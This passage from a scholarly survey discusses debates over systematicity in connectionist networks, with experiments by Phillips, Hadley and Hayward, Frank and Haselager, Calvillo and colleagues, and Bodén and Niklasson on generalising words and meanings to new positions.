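The upper line implies that *q*₁ is greater than *q*₂, and the lower line implies the reverse. No single unit can satisfy both, so the network needs at least two hidden units to separate the cases. If "Mary" never comes second in training, the network has no examples of the cases in the lower line to learn from.

Phillips applied the same reasoning to several related designs, including Pollack's RAAM. He also expected Niklasson and van Gelder's network to fail if it had to answer questions about particular symbols in a formula, but he did not test this. The analysis depends on the task as well as the network, since the same kind of recurrent network could repeat a pair but not answer questions about it.

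However, a network can still generalise words to new positions when their codes are localist. In the 1994 experiment that Phillips offered as a case of strong systematicity, the words had localist codes, and the network used Smolensky's tensor product to bind each word to a vector for its position, so the same weights processed a word in any position. The network correctly answered 92% of the questions about nouns in new positions when no noun had occurred as both agent and patient in training, and all such questions when at least three of the five nouns had occurred in both positions.

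The network also accepted nouns in the verb's position, and Phillips remarked that it was perhaps "too systematic". Hadley's definition doesn't penalise this, because it requires a network to extend words to new positions where they are allowed, but not to reject them where they aren't. The experiment also shows that a modeller can build in the independence of word and position through the connections instead of the input codes, so localist inputs alone do not guarantee that a network learned this independence from training.

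### Similar codes and human reasoning

Niklasson and van Gelder could defend similar codes as the product of earlier learning. If people have met "red" and "green" in similar contexts, they may represent the two words similarly, and what they learn about one will carry over to the other. Phillips accepted that this could explain some generalisation but denied that it could explain systematicity in general.

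Phillips's example is the inference from "John painted the chair red" to the colour of the chair. A network that has learned similar codes for colours can extend the inference from "red" to "green". But people can also extend it to "mango", which they know as a fruit, and to "aka", the Japanese word for red, which most English speakers have never seen. A defender of the explanation by similarity can answer that "mango" and "red" both name things, or that "aka" consists of familiar letters. Phillips replied that these similarities are so remote that a network would need training on other odd words before it could handle "mango" and "aka".

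A word may also need different codes in different sentences. Phillips notes that "dogs" is a noun in "John loves dogs" but a verb meaning to follow relentlessly in "John dogs Mary". A code that always marks "dogs" as a noun would be misleading in the second sentence, where only the context shows the word's role.

Phillips's most general argument uses the transverse patterning task, in which three items form a loop: A predicts B, B predicts C and C predicts A. Once people have learned the pattern with a few sets of items, they can work out the rest of a new set from a single pair. Suppose they learn that a triangle predicts a square. If the remaining item is a circle, the square predicts the circle, and if it is a pentagon, the square predicts the pentagon. The similarity between the codes for triangle and square is the same in both cases, so it cannot determine the answer. The argument assumes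 that the network's weights stay fixed during testing.

Phillips inferred that people could do this task from their success on a harder one, which Phillips and Halford describe in *Systematicity* (1997). He reported no experiment on the easier task itself. In the harder task, participants saw a meaningless string such as PEJ together with a shape, and had to predict another string. The four strings corresponded to the corners of a square and the two shapes to horizontal and vertical moves, but participants were not told this. Each task had eight combinations of string and shape. After up to six rounds, participants went on to a new task with the same structure but new strings and shapes.

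On their first pass through the fourth task, twelve participants made an average of 2.00 errors. Someone who relied only on statistical regularities, such as the fact that no string ever predicts itself, would have averaged 3.34. People who used the first two answers to work out the correspondence and then deduced the other six would be expected to make about two errors. The statistical evidence is modest, because the reported difference is significant at the 5% level only on a one-sided test.

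Phillips and Halford compared this with a feedforward network under very favourable conditions. They trained the network on one task, then reset only the connections from the unit for one string. They retrained it on seven of the eight combinations in a new task and tested it on the eighth. It was right in two of ten runs, which is no better than guessing. In all four runs where it had learned the seven combinations, it got the eighth wrong.

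The human results are evidence that people can reason with unfamiliar material, despite scientists' poor performance on abstract modus tollens. They are weaker evidence about how people learn language. Hadley argues in *Very Rapid Induction of General Patterns* (2001) that people solve transverse patterning with skills they already have. Phillips had told him that participants knew all three shapes in advance, so they could reason by analogy and elimination. The network had no such skills, so its failure shows little about whether similar codes would let it apply one known pattern to new items. The same objection applies to the four-string task, which people can also reason about.

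Hadley also questioned whether tests with invented words justify localist codes. The psychologist Gary Marcus had observed that people who hear "a rose is a rose" and "a frog is a frog" can complete "a blicket is a ...". But English speakers know all the sounds and letters in "blicket", so a plausible distributed code for it would contain nothing new to them. Hadley agreed with Marcus and Phillips that their examples were hard for connectionists, but he thought the difficulty was getting a single network to combine separate skills.

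### Simple recurrent networks that predict words

In tests of word prediction, a network can receive a word as input in a new position without having to produce it there. The "John and boy" experiment by Christiansen and Nick Chater is an example. Phillips objected that the network didn't need any information about "boy" to predict a plural verb after this phrase, because its context units already contained information about "John and", and in training a plural verb had followed "John and" combined with many other nouns.

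Phillips thought a better test was whether the network predicted the new word itself. In another of Christiansen and Chater's experiments, the network correctly predicted a noun after "Mary's" but did not predict "girl" or "girls", the two nouns that were new to that position. He concluded that neither experiment supported a claim of strong systematicity.

Van der Velde, van der Voort van der Kleij and de Kamps (2004), in *Lack of combinatorial productivity in language processing with simple recurrent networks*, reported that these networks failed an easier test. They were concerned with how many sentences a person can understand. With a thousand choices for each noun, name and verb, the pattern of "John loves dogs and Mary loves cats" alone yields 10<sup>18</sup> sentences. A learner can meet only a tiny fraction of them, so to understand the rest it must be at least weakly systematic.

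The researchers divided eight nouns and eight verbs into four groups. One group contained "boy", "girl", "sees" and "hears", and another contained "dog", "cat", "chases" and "kicks". Every training sentence used words from a single group, so the training set included "boy sees girl" and "dog chases cat" but not "dog sees cat". The sentences were either simple or contained a relative clause with "who". They trained ten networks on localist codes and measured how much of the networks' output activity went to words of a grammatically impossible category.

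For sentences from the training corpus, this share was 0.061 on average. It rose to 0.250 when a sentence mixed words from two groups, and to 0.309 with words from four. Van der Velde and colleagues found a similar pattern in the network's predictions after a random string of seven words, so the networks seemed to rely mostly on associations between individual words. In a further experiment, the corpus linked words from different groups indirectly, with the sentences "boy sees girl", "dog hears cat", "boy follows cat" and "dog loves girl", but the networks still failed on "boy hears girl".

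Other researchers disputed how general this failure was. Frank (2006), in *Learn more by training less*, found that simple recurrent networks do show weak systematicity of this kind. Farkas and Crocker attribute the earlier failure to overfitting, in which a large network learns the details of its training examples rather than the general pattern, and report that Frank obtained some generalisation by enlarging the vocabulary. Their explanation is credible because van der Velde and colleagues presented the same 32 simple sentences a thousand times in the first phase of training.

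Brakel and Frank (2009), in *Strong systematicity in sentence processing by simple recurrent networks*, then reported success on a harder test, again with localist codes. Their language had twelve nouns: three for women and girls, three for men and boys, and six for animals. In the training sentences, subjects were always female or animal nouns, and objects were always male or animal nouns. The 10,800 test sentences reversed the roles of the male and female nouns, left out the animals, and contained relative clauses, as in "men that chase girls follow women".

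The researchers trained ten networks on 25,000 sentences, with ten passes through the set. They scored each prediction by its similarity to the true probabilities of the next word, with 1 as a perfect score. They compared the networks with Markov models, which predict the next word by counting what followed the same one, two or more words in training. This baseline was unusually strict because at each point in a sentence they used whichever Markov model did best, which they could identify only because they knew the correct probabilities.

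The networks averaged 0.906 on the test sentences, against 0.792 for the best Markov models. Even the worst network scored 0.856. The difference was especially clear after the first word. In training, "men" never began a sentence and often ended one, so the Markov models wrongly predicted that the sentence would end, while the networks' predictions were nearly perfect. Phillips's objection to the "John and boy" test still partly applies here, because much the same continuations can follow any noun at the start of a sentence. But the networks also had to overcome a misleading association between "men" and the end of a sentence.

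The average score doesn't show whether the networks predicted nouns in new positions. When an object is due, the grammar makes female, male and animal nouns equally likely as groups. A network that predicted only male and animal nouns, in their training proportions, would still score about 0.77 at that point. An overall score of 0.906 is therefore compatible with a network that can process "girls" as an object but never predicts it as one. The positions may also not have been entirely new. The training grammar allowed sentences like "girls chase men that see boys", in which "men" is the object of the main clause but the men also do the seeing.

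The network's learned weights help explain its success. Brakel and Frank analysed the connections from the input units and found that the nouns formed one cluster, with hardly any division by gender. Animal nouns shared the subject position with female nouns and the object position with male nouns. Brakel and Frank suggest that this led the network to represent both groups like the animal nouns, and therefore like each other. They predicted that more animal nouns would improve performance, but did not test this.

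In van der Velde and colleagues' main experiment, by contrast, the groups had only "who" and the full stop in common. This may be one reason their networks failed at Hadley's lowest grade while Brakel and Frank's succeeded on new positions. Hadley's grades specify which positions a word has occupied, but not how many other words connect those positions. Such differences, along with the amount and variety of training, may matter as much as the grade.

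### How much a code may contain

Hadley's definition of strong systematicity covers the training corpus and the network's performance, but not how words are encoded. With the right encoding, a test of words in new positions becomes trivial to pass. Phillips imagines placing five names on a single scale, with Ann at 0.1, Bill at 0.3, John at 0.5 and so on. To reproduce a pair of names, a network needs only to copy two numbers. Three suitable pairs are enough to fix the weights of a simple linear network, which will then copy every other pair, including those with names in positions they never occupied in training.

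If the code contained only the syntactic category, "cat chases mouse" and "mouse chases cat" would both reach the network as noun, verb, noun. Once the network had been trained on one, the other would not be new to it. Van der Velde and colleagues decided against marking categories in their codes because this would reintroduce the division between grammatical rules and vocabulary that recurrent networks were supposed to avoid. They also pointed out that a network working only with categories could not distinguish who was chasing whom.

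But forbidding the code to carry any information about a word beyond its identity would be too strict. When Hadley's Susie first uses "otter" as a subject, she already has evidence that it is a noun from hearing her mother use it in a sentence. A reasonable rule is that a code may contain whatever the network has learned from its training, provided the experimenter counts all of that training as part of the corpus. Information the experimenter adds by hand should not count as the network's achievement.

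Brakel and Frank's networks satisfy this rule because they began with localist codes and learned the similarity between nouns from the training sentences. Chalmers's model does not, because it has a ready-made feature for each word class. Niklasson and van Gelder's network learned how to use the label "Proposition", but the experimenters supplied the label for s. Before the test, the network had already received the component associated with that label in every position open to a proposition symbol, as part of the codes for p, q and r. When s first appeared to the left of a connective, the network had therefore already encountered the information about its category in that position.

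The rule still requires judgement, because words can share features that are unrelated to their grammar. "Blicket" shares letters with nouns and verbs alike, so having seen those letters does little to make "blicket" familiar to a network as a subject. But a component that only proposition symbols share makes s familiar in exactly the respect being tested. To decide whether a position is new for a word, an experimenter has to know which features of its code carry information about syntactic categories, and therefore which categories the language has.

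## Hadley's semantic systematicity: assigning meanings to words in new positions

Brakel and Frank's networks predicted suitable continuations for sentences with nouns in new positions, but their output did not represent who was chasing whom. In 1994, Hadley had already defined a stricter grade that requires such a representation. A system has semantic systematicity if it is strongly systematic and also assigns appropriate meanings to all the words in the new test sentences.

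### What the definition adds

Suppose a network has been trained on sentences where "Mary" appears only as a subject, and the test sentence is "Pat loves Mary". A network that predicts words succeeds if it predicts a noun after "loves" and a full stop after the second noun. It could make the same predictions for "Mary loves Pat". A semantically systematic network has to respond differently to the two sentences, because Mary is loved in the first and does the loving in the second.

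The meanings of the separate words do not capture this difference, since both sentences contain the same three words. Hadley and Hayward restated the definition in 1995 to require that the network assign appropriate meaning representations to whole sentences. This is clearer than the 1994 wording, which works only if a word's meaning in a sentence includes its role there.

Examining the network alone cannot show whether a meaning is appropriate. The experimenter needs a correct meaning for each test sentence and a way of comparing the network's output with it, and both depend on a theory of what meanings are. Hadley and Hayward used propositions built from concepts and roles. Hadley later gave a more general condition, that the representation of the whole sentence must be able, in principle, to "constrain the set of situations which could render the sentence true". Frank and Haselager (2006)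 quote this condition from a 2004 paper in *Robust Semantic Systematicity and Distributed Representations in a Connectionist Model*. Under it, the representation of "Pat loves Mary" need not have separate parts for Pat, loving and Mary. Bodén and Niklasson instead looked for a word's content in the contexts where it occurred in training.

### Hadley and Hayward's network

Hadley and Hayward built a network for a language of 21 words: twelve names, eight verbs and "who". It includes simple sentences, such as "Jane sees Bill", and sentences with relative clauses, such as "Jane sees Bill who likes Mary". Each word has its own input node. The output is a semantic layer, which has the following parts before training begins:

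- A concept node for each person and each action, such as JANE and SEE.
- Four proposition nodes, each with its own role nodes for agent, action and patient. One represents the main proposition. The other three represent relative clauses, and each has an additional node that attaches the clause to the person it describes.
- Binding nodes, which connect every person to every agent node and every patient node, and every action to every action node.

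In the meaning of "Jane sees Bill", active binding nodes join JANE to the agent role, SEE to the action role and BILL to the patient role of the main proposition.

During training, the experimenters activated the nodes that represented the complete, correct meaning of a sentence, then presented its words one at a time. The network learned by a Hebbian rule, which strengthens a connection when the nodes at both ends are active together and does not calculate any error.

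The first thing the network had to learn was which word goes with which concept. Every word node started with a weak connection, of weight 0.001, to every concept node and proposition node. While "Jane" was the current word in "Jane sees Bill", its connections to JANE, SEE and BILL all grew, although only the connection to JANE was correct. But JANE was active whenever "Jane" occurred, while SEE and BILL were active in only some of those sentences, so the correct connection grew more often. Hadley and Hayward strengthened this tendency by making each increase 0.0005 × *R*, where *R* is the weight of the connection divided by the average weight of all connections into the same node. Connections that were already strong therefore grew faster. The weights into any one node could not add up to more than 1, and training ended when every node had reached that limit. By then the correct connections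 were often a hundred times stronger than the accidental ones.

The network also had to learn the order of the roles. When "Jane" activates JANE, activity passes through the binding node to the agent role, which rises from its initial level of 1 to its maximum of 3 and stays there. "Sees" then raises the action role in the same way, and "Bill" raises the patient role. After each word, the connection from the proposition node to each role grows in proportion to that role's activity. The agent role has been at its maximum for all three words, the action role for two and the patient role for one, so the agent's connection ends up strongest and the patient's weakest.

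In testing, the network receives only the words. The main proposition node becomes active, and its role nodes compete. The agent role wins because it has the strongest connection. "Jane" then activates JANE, which binds to the agent role. The remaining roles compete again, so SEE binds to the action role and BILL to the patient role. If "who" comes next, it activates one of the other proposition nodes, whose agent role binds to the most recently active person, here Bill. The activity of earlier concepts decays slightly at each step, so the network can attach each clause to the right person.

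Each training corpus had 1,370 sentences. Three quarters were simple, and the rest contained relative clauses, none of them nested inside another. Eight of the twelve names occurred only as subjects or only as objects. The network usually finished training after about 1,000 sentences. Hadley and Hayward compare this with the more than one million sentences that the language allows without nested relative clauses, but nearly all of those contain a relative clause. With eight names restricted, there are at most 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 different simple sentences to train on. Since no sentence could occur more than twice, a corpus with about 1,000 simple sentences must have included nearly all of these 512.

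The test set had 6,006 sentences. The experimenters generated 4,000 at random from the whole language and just over 2,000 with a name in a position it had not occupied in training. They wrote six by hand to test deep embedding. They trained a separate network on each of 100 corpora, and every network produced exactly the correct meaning for every test sentence, including those with three relative clauses nested inside one another.

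### How much structure was built in

These results satisfy Hadley's definition, and Hadley and Hayward can explain them in detail. Their explanation also shows why restricting the names made the test no harder. Suppose "Mary" occurs only as a subject in training. The network learns to connect the word with MARY, which already has a binding node for the patient role, as every other person does. Training does not alter this node. When "Mary" follows a verb in testing, only the patient role is left, so MARY binds to it. The network did not have to learn from its corpus that anyone who can be an agent can also be a patient, because the experimenters had built this into it.

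Other features of the network limit it to this language. It has three proposition nodes for relative clauses, so it cannot represent a fourth. It also learns a single order of roles, which works because the language has no passive. In "Mary is loved by John", the same order would make Mary the agent.

Hadley and Hayward describe the training as unsupervised because nobody corrects the network's output. But they supply the full meaning of every training sentence, which a child would have to work out from the situation. Hadley had criticised St. John and McClelland for relying on ready-made structured meanings, but he and Hayward relied on them openly too. They wanted to combine connectionist methods with the classical idea that activating a complex meaning involves activating its constituents, and did not regard their model as a refutation of Fodor and Pylyshyn. In the longer *Strong Semantic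 Systematicity from Hebbian Connectionist Learning* (1997), they add that the network's complex representations "spatially contain" their constituents.

Derek Monner and James Reggia conclude in *Emergent latent symbol systems in recurrent neural networks* (2013) that such a network is hard to present as a counterexample to Fodor and Pylyshyn, because its architecture contains all the atomic symbols and exactly the bindings it will need, so it can produce only valid propositions. Frank and Haselager call a related model by Hadley and Vlad Cardei one of the few robust demonstrations of semantic systematicity, but attribute much of its success to its wiring. Aizawa objected that Hadley and Hayward had exhibited systematicity without explaining it.

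The model can still be defended as an account of language learning. Before training, the network could not interpret any sentences, and Hadley thought that children understand a good deal about people and actions before they learn the words for them. On that view, learning a language largely consists of connecting words and word order to thoughts that already have structure. The model shows that a simple learning rule can make these connections for a small language. But it presupposes the systematicity of thought, which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted explained.

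### Learning syntax from the meanings of words

Hadley then tried to do without ready-made propositions. In *Syntactic Systematicity Arising from Semantic Predictions in a Hebbian-Competitive Network*, Hadley, Arnold and Cardei (1998) trained a network to predict the typical meaning of the next word from the current one. They hypothesised that syntactic systematicity derives largely from regularities in meaning. They aimed at strong systematicity rather than semantic systematicity, since the network predicts features of single words and does not represent the meaning of a whole sentence. A fuller study with a fourth author followed in 2001 under the same title.

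The experimenters described each of twelve nouns and ten verbs with a subset of 35 features. Noun features included "animate", "barks" and "has-weight", and verb features included "rapid" and "involves-contact". As in the earlier model, eight of the twelve nouns occurred only as subjects or only as objects in training. The experimenters trained the network on four corpora of 1,000 sentences each, presenting each sentence twelve times on average.

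The last three corpora introduced ten new words that had no features. When one of these words appeared, the network's prediction became the word's default meaning. A new word after "dogs", for example, would receive features typical of verbs. A procedure outside the network assigned only the predicted features that were strong enough.

Hadley and colleagues tested the network on 3,000 sentences in which every noun could be a subject or an object. They averaged the features that the network predicted after the eight restricted nouns and any new ones, and compared this with the average features of the words that actually came next. The cosine of the angle between the two averages, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, was above 0.99, almost the same as for the unrestricted nouns.

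This is weak evidence of strong systematicity because the network had no memory, so its predictions depended only on the current word. It could not distinguish "dogs" at the start of a sentence from "dogs" at the end, and it predicted verb features equally strongly in both places. A noun in a new position was therefore not a new input for this network. Hadley and colleagues partly acknowledge this problem, pointing out that the lack of memory also explains why deep embedding did not reduce accuracy, and they planned to add memory layers. Averaging over thousands of words could also hide mistakes in particular sentences.

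The features raise the same problem as the codes in Chalmers's model. Every noun had the features "has-weight", "has-size", "has-shape" and "has-location", and no verb had any of them, so they identify a word as a noun as reliably as a label would. Hadley could answer that a child can learn these facts about the world by handling chairs and balls, which is a better justification than Chalmers had for a feature that simply marks the word class. But it covers only nouns for physical objects, not nouns such as "idea" and "game", because ideas and games have no weight.

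### Sentences as situations

Frank and Haselager represented a sentence as a description of a situation, which avoided both propositions and word features. Their microworld has two people, Bob and Jilly, who play soccer, hide-and-seek or computer games, or play with a dog, either inside or outside. Only certain things can happen there. Soccer takes place outside, for instance, and Bob and Jilly cannot both win.

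A list of numbers can represent a situation in such a world. In a simplified example with four observed moments, Bob and Jilly play soccer at the first two, and Bob is outside at the first three. The vector for playing soccer is (1, 1, 0, 0), and the vector for Bob being outside is (1, 1, 1, 0). Bob is outside at three of the four moments, so without further information the probability that he is outside is 0.75. But he is outside at every moment when they play soccer, so anyone who knows the soccer vector can infer that Bob is outside, even though no part of that vector stands for Bob.

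In the actual model, a learning algorithm compressed many such observations into vectors of 150 numbers between 0 and 1. If *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the numbers for two situations in position *i*, then "not *p*" has 1 − *p*ᵢ in that position, "*p* and *q*" has *p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ, and "*p* or *q*" has *p*ᵢ + *q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ. For any output vector *X*, the degree to which it supports *p* is

τ(*p*|*X*) = Σ *p*ᵢ*x*ᵢ / Σ *x*ᵢ

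This value estimates the probability of *p* in the situation that *X* represents. It makes Hadley's condition precise, because a vector constrains the possible situations by making some more probable and others less probable.

Frank and Haselager used a recurrent network with localist codes for 20 words. They left its recurrent connections at their random starting weights and trained only the layers that turned its internal activity into a situation vector. The training set consisted of 10,000 sentences drawn at random from a language of 3,558 sentences. They excluded sentences in which "Bob" was the object of "beats" or "Jilly" was the object of "loses to", as well as sentences about playing with the dog inside or playing hide-and-seek outside.

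They scored each test sentence by how far the network's output raised the probability of the situation *p* that the sentence described:

(τ(*p*|*X*) − τ(*p*)) / (τ(*p*|*p*) − τ(*p*))

Here τ(*p*) is the probability of *p* before the network reads the sentence. The score is 1 if the output is perfect, 0 if the sentence makes no difference, and negative if the output makes the correct situation less probable. The averages for ten networks were as follows.

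| Test sentences | Game | Outcome | Place | Whole situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 with "Bob" or "Jilly" as a new object | 0.80 | 0.30 | – | 0.28 |
| 14 with a new combination of game and place | 0.29 | – | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| 100 chosen at random | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Frank and Haselager conclude that the network clearly behaves systematically, since the averages were all significantly above zero and few sentences had negative scores. They varied the size of the network and one other setting, and found positive averages for all but the smallest networks. This matters because they accept part of Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand, and systematicity that appears only under carefully chosen settings could be an accident.

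A positive score is a low standard for assigning an appropriate meaning, however. If a perfect output would raise the probability that Jilly won from 0.5 to 1, an output that scores 0.28 raises it only to 0.64. The network's output makes the right situation more probable, while Hadley and Hayward's network produced exactly the right proposition. The scores for whole situations were also less than half as high for the new sentences as for the random sentences, some of which may have appeared in training.

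It is also debatable whether the objects were in new positions. "Jilly loses to Bob" was a permitted training sentence, and Frank and Haselager themselves describe "Bob" as the object of "loses to". If that is the same position as the object of "beats", then "Jilly beats Bob" puts no word in a new position and tests only for Hadley's weak grade. The network could also get this sentence right without using the word "Bob", because training could include "Jilly beats someone", which also means that Jilly won. This shortcut does not work for "someone beats Bob", and the average covers both kinds of sentence.

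The 14 sentences about games and places are a better test of meaning, although none of them puts a word in a new syntactic position. The network had never received the vector for playing with the dog inside, yet it moved towards that situation when it processed the sentence. The situation was new, but Hadley's grades do not measure that kind of novelty.

Frank, Haselager and Iris van Rooij developed the approach further in *Connectionist Semantic Systematicity* (2009). Calvillo, Brouwer and Crocker describe the larger microworld used in that study in *Semantic Systematicity in Connectionist Language Production* (2021). In it, Charlie, Heidi and Sophia play three games and play with three toys in four places. There are 44 basic events, such as Charlie playing chess, and the language has 40 words that form 13,556 sentences. Frank and his colleagues sampled 25,000 moments from this world and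 again compressed them into vectors of 150 numbers. They trained a simple recurrent network to turn sentences into these vectors, and it generalised to new sentences and new situations to varying degrees. They concluded that the network became systematic by exploiting structure in the world, in the language and in the relation between the two. If so, systematicity need not come from the design of the mind, contrary to what Fodor and Pylyshyn had argued.

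This definition of an appropriate meaning works only if someone can list every basic event and sample the world. In *Getting real about systematicity* (2014), Frank doubts that we can learn much about real cognition from demonstrations in such hand-made miniature domains, including his own. In that chapter he instead trained a network on 702,412 sentences from the British National Corpus. No list of correct meanings exists for those sentences, and he evaluated the network by how well it predicted the next word, a test that semantic systematicity was meant to go beyond.

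### Could such networks contain hidden symbols?

Monner and Reggia suspected that the 2009 network might be a symbol system after all. Its creators claimed that it had the same combinatorial properties as a classical symbol system, and Monner and Reggia replied that these properties largely define such a system. They proposed that the symbols might be "latent", existing as learned patterns of activity rather than as dedicated nodes like those of Hadley and Hayward.

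Research on vector symbolic architectures shows how such symbols can work. In a scene where object 2 is red, the label for object 2 might be (1, −1, 1, −1) and "red" might be (1, 1, −1, −1), so that no single unit stands for the object or the colour. Multiplying the two vectors position by position gives (1, −1, −1, 1), which represents the combination. Multiplying this by the label again gives (1, 1, −1, −1), the vector for "red". A network can add several such combinations into one memory and still approximately recover the colour of object 2.

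Monner and Reggia trained their own recurrent network on a task that requires this kind of memory. The network first received a scene of two to four objects, one feature at a time, and then a sentence such as "the blue pyramid is on the green block" as an unbroken series of speech sounds. It had to identify the objects the sentence was about, and it generalised to new scenes and sentences. A simplified version showed that the network stored and retrieved information by operations like the multiplication above, along with adding and reordering the numbers.

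This supports the claim that training can produce a working symbol system in a network that did not start with one. It does not show that the 2009 network contains one, and Monner and Reggia say they know of no analysis of its internal representations that would settle whether it does. Their argument from combinatorial properties is less convincing by itself than their analysis of the simplified network, which identifies the operations that produce the behaviour. If behaving combinatorially were enough to make a network a symbol system, no network could ever be a counterexample to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

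### From situations to sentences

Calvillo and colleagues reversed the task and trained a network to produce sentences from situations, using the 2009 microworld and nearly the same language. Besides the original vectors, they used a simpler representation of 44 numbers, each giving the probability of one basic event in the situation. Another input specified whether the sentence should be active or passive. At each step, the network produced the most probable next word, which then served as input for the next step.

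The passive makes this language more demanding than Hadley and Hayward's, because "Charlie plays chess" and "chess is played by Charlie" express the same situation with different subjects. The sentences described 782 distinct situations, of which 424 had both active and passive descriptions and 358 had only active ones. Calvillo and colleagues tested the network on situations it had met in only one voice and on entirely new ones. It succeeded in all these conditions and could typically produce every sentence that the language allowed for a given situation. When they tested words in new syntactic roles, it produced the expected sentences in most cases, but did better when the language offered no other way to describe the situation. This pattern is sensible, since a speaker has no need to use a word in an unfamiliar role if a familiar sentence will do. But it makes the result harder to grade,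 because a network that avoids the new sentence may still be able to produce it.

The network failed completely on situations that the rules of the microworld exclude, producing sentences about similar but possible situations instead. Calvillo and colleagues attribute its successes to the regularities of the microworld. This would explain the failure too, since those regularities provide little basis for describing a situation that violates them.

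Soccer takes place only in the street in this microworld, but anyone who understands "Charlie plays soccer in the street" also understands "Charlie plays soccer in the bedroom". Calvillo and colleagues had to remove 5,355 of the 13,556 sentences, about 40%, because they described impossible situations and so had empty vectors. By Fodor and Pylyshyn's standard, a mind that could not understand those sentences would have a serious gap in its understanding. Hadley's definition cannot be applied to these sentences until someone decides what their appropriate meanings are, and the microworld does not supply any.

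## Bodén and Niklasson's context-based semantic systematicity and Hadley's objections

Hadley and Hayward built the parts of meanings into their network by hand, and Frank and Haselager derived meanings from a miniature world. Mikael Bodén and Lars Niklasson tried to supply less of the meaning themselves. They argued that a network's only source of meaning is its training set, and that a network can be systematic by following the patterns in that set instead of the syntax of sentences. *Content, Context and Connectionist Networks* (Niklasson and Bodén, 1999) sets out the argument with a small example about birds. Their longer article, *Semantic Systematicity and Context in Connectionist Networks*, appeared in *Connection Science* in 2000.

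### Content as what the weights can extract

Phillips had left connectionists two ways to explain strong systematicity. They could find a network that achieves it with localist codes, or justify giving similar codes to similar words. Niklasson and Bodén took the second option. They could have justified the codes empirically, by measuring how far human systematicity extends, but they gave a four-step technical argument based on how networks form their internal vectors.

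1. The only context a network has is its training set. A person who reads about a penguin can draw on memories of zoos and films, but a network has only the other items in its training set.
2. Training organises the network's vectors according to this context, so their positions are not arbitrary.
3. The content of a vector is whatever the network's weights can extract from it.
4. A process that works on these vectors can therefore be systematic with respect to the training context, even if it is not sensitive to syntax.

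The third step relies on the psychologist Stephen Palmer, who argued in *Fundamental Aspects of Cognitive Representation* (1978) that a representation contains only the information "for which operations are defined to obtain it". On this view, a photograph of a clock contains the time for someone who can read a clock face, but not for someone who can't. Herbert Simon similarly compared representations by what information a computer could extract from them and how much computation this would take.

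In a network, the weights and the receiving units carry out these operations. Niklasson and Bodén illustrate this with a single output unit *z* that receives two numbers, *x* and *y*:

*z* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*s*</sup>), where *s* = 9.4*y* − 3.7*x* − 3.2

The output *z* is close to 1 when *s* is well above zero and close to 0 when *s* is well below zero. For example, the point *x* = 0.2, *y* = 0.9 gives an output of 0.99, while *x* = 0.8, *y* = 0.3 gives 0.03. The points where *s* is zero form a straight line that divides the possible vectors into two regions. For this unit, the content of a vector is the region it lies in. Anyone who knows the weights can therefore work out how the unit will classify a vector it has never received.

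The fourth step departs from Fodor and Pylyshyn, for whom the content of a complex representation depends on the meanings of its parts and on their arrangement. Niklasson and Bodén treat syntax as one kind of context among others, because a training set may contain syntactic patterns that a network can learn to follow. The philosopher Pierre Livet had already defended a similar position in *Connexionnisme et fonctionnalisme* (1995), where he held that networks' compositionality is limited to their training context and that their systematicity depends on some domain of relevance. David Chalmers, in *Deep Systematicity and Connectionist Representation*, used the term "deep systematicity" for a related idea, in which the organisation of a learned vector space reflects the structure of what the vectors represent.

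In discussions of language, "context" often means the words around a given word. O'Reilly, Petrov and colleagues, in *How Limited Systematicity Emerges*, use the sentences "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana", where readers interpret "flies" and "like" differently because of this context. Niklasson and Bodén's network doesn't adjust meanings in this way. Each object's vector depends on the whole training set, but after training the network uses the same stored vector in every assertion about that object.

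### Ernie the sparrow and Tweety the penguin

Niklasson and Bodén thought it too difficult to specify the complete context of a natural language, so they chose a small domain of defaults and exceptions, in which birds can fly but penguins, which are birds, cannot. They argued that a fair comparison between classical and connectionist systems must let both make the same assumptions about the domain. This is reasonable, since a classical system could not infer that Ernie flies without a premise such as "Ernie is a sparrow".

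Their architecture consists of three connected networks:

- The objects encoder is a RAAM that learns which class each object belongs to. It combines the localist code for "ernie" with the vector for Sparrow to produce the vector for Ernie. In the same way, it builds Tweety from "tweety" and Penguin, and builds both Sparrow and Penguin from their own codes and Bird.
- The assertions encoder is a second RAAM. It combines Ernie with Fly to produce (Ernie Fly), which works like a question about whether Ernie flies. It then adds an answer to produce ((Ernie Fly) Can) or ((Ernie Fly) Cannot).
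- The inference network turns the vector for a question into the vector for its answer. Niklasson and Bodén trained it on three inferences: birds can fly, sparrows can fly, and penguins cannot.

Errors pass back from the inference network to the assertions encoder, and from there to the objects encoder. Niklasson and Bodén call this contextual feedback and present it as an extension of a technique that Chrisman published in 1991. With this feedback, training adjusts an object's vector to suit the object's class, the assertions that contain it and any inferences that involve it.

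In the test, the inference network correctly answered (Ernie Fly) and (Tweety Fly), neither of which was among its three training inferences. To show why, Niklasson and Bodén gave each encoder only two hidden units, so that every vector could be plotted as a point in two dimensions, with coordinates between 0 and 1.

1. The objects encoder must be able to recover Penguin from the vector for Tweety. Training therefore moves Tweety into the region of the diagram that decodes as "member of Penguin", where both coordinates are above 0.5.
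2. The assertions encoder must be able to recover Tweety from (Tweety Fly). This places (Tweety Fly) in a region that it would share with similar assertions about other penguins.
3. The inference network has two dividing lines of its own. A point on the positive side of both lines produces an output with both coordinates above 0.5. The assertions encoder always decodes such an output as Cannot.

(Bird Fly) and (Penguin Fly) have the same form but require opposite answers, and the network distinguishes them by their positions, without looking up a rule about penguins. This is what Niklasson and Bodén mean by a process that is sensitive to context instead of syntax. A classical system can also draw both conclusions if it has the class hierarchy and a rule that exceptions override defaults. Niklasson and Bodén grant that symbolic systems can easily explain tasks of this kind, so the example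 only shows an alternative explanation.

The regions in the second and third steps don't match exactly. Niklasson and Bodén point out that a new penguin might produce an assertion vector of about (1.0, 0.3). The inference network would probably turn this into a vector with a first coordinate near 0 and a second well below 0.5, which decodes as Can. The network would then class the new penguin as a flying bird, even though the objects encoder correctly represented it as a penguin.

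Another, stranger feature of the diagram is that the vector for Bird lies inside the region for members of Sparrow. This happened because Niklasson and Bodén paired Bird, which has no class above it, with an empty item, "nil", coded as (0, 0), and the encoder happened to develop almost the same vector for Sparrow. They say this is not essential to their purpose, and the network did draw the right conclusions about birds. But by their own definition of content, the weights that extract an object's class give the same result for Bird as for a sparrow, a kind of collision that is hard to avoid with only two coordinates.

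### Conflicting evidence in D1 and D2

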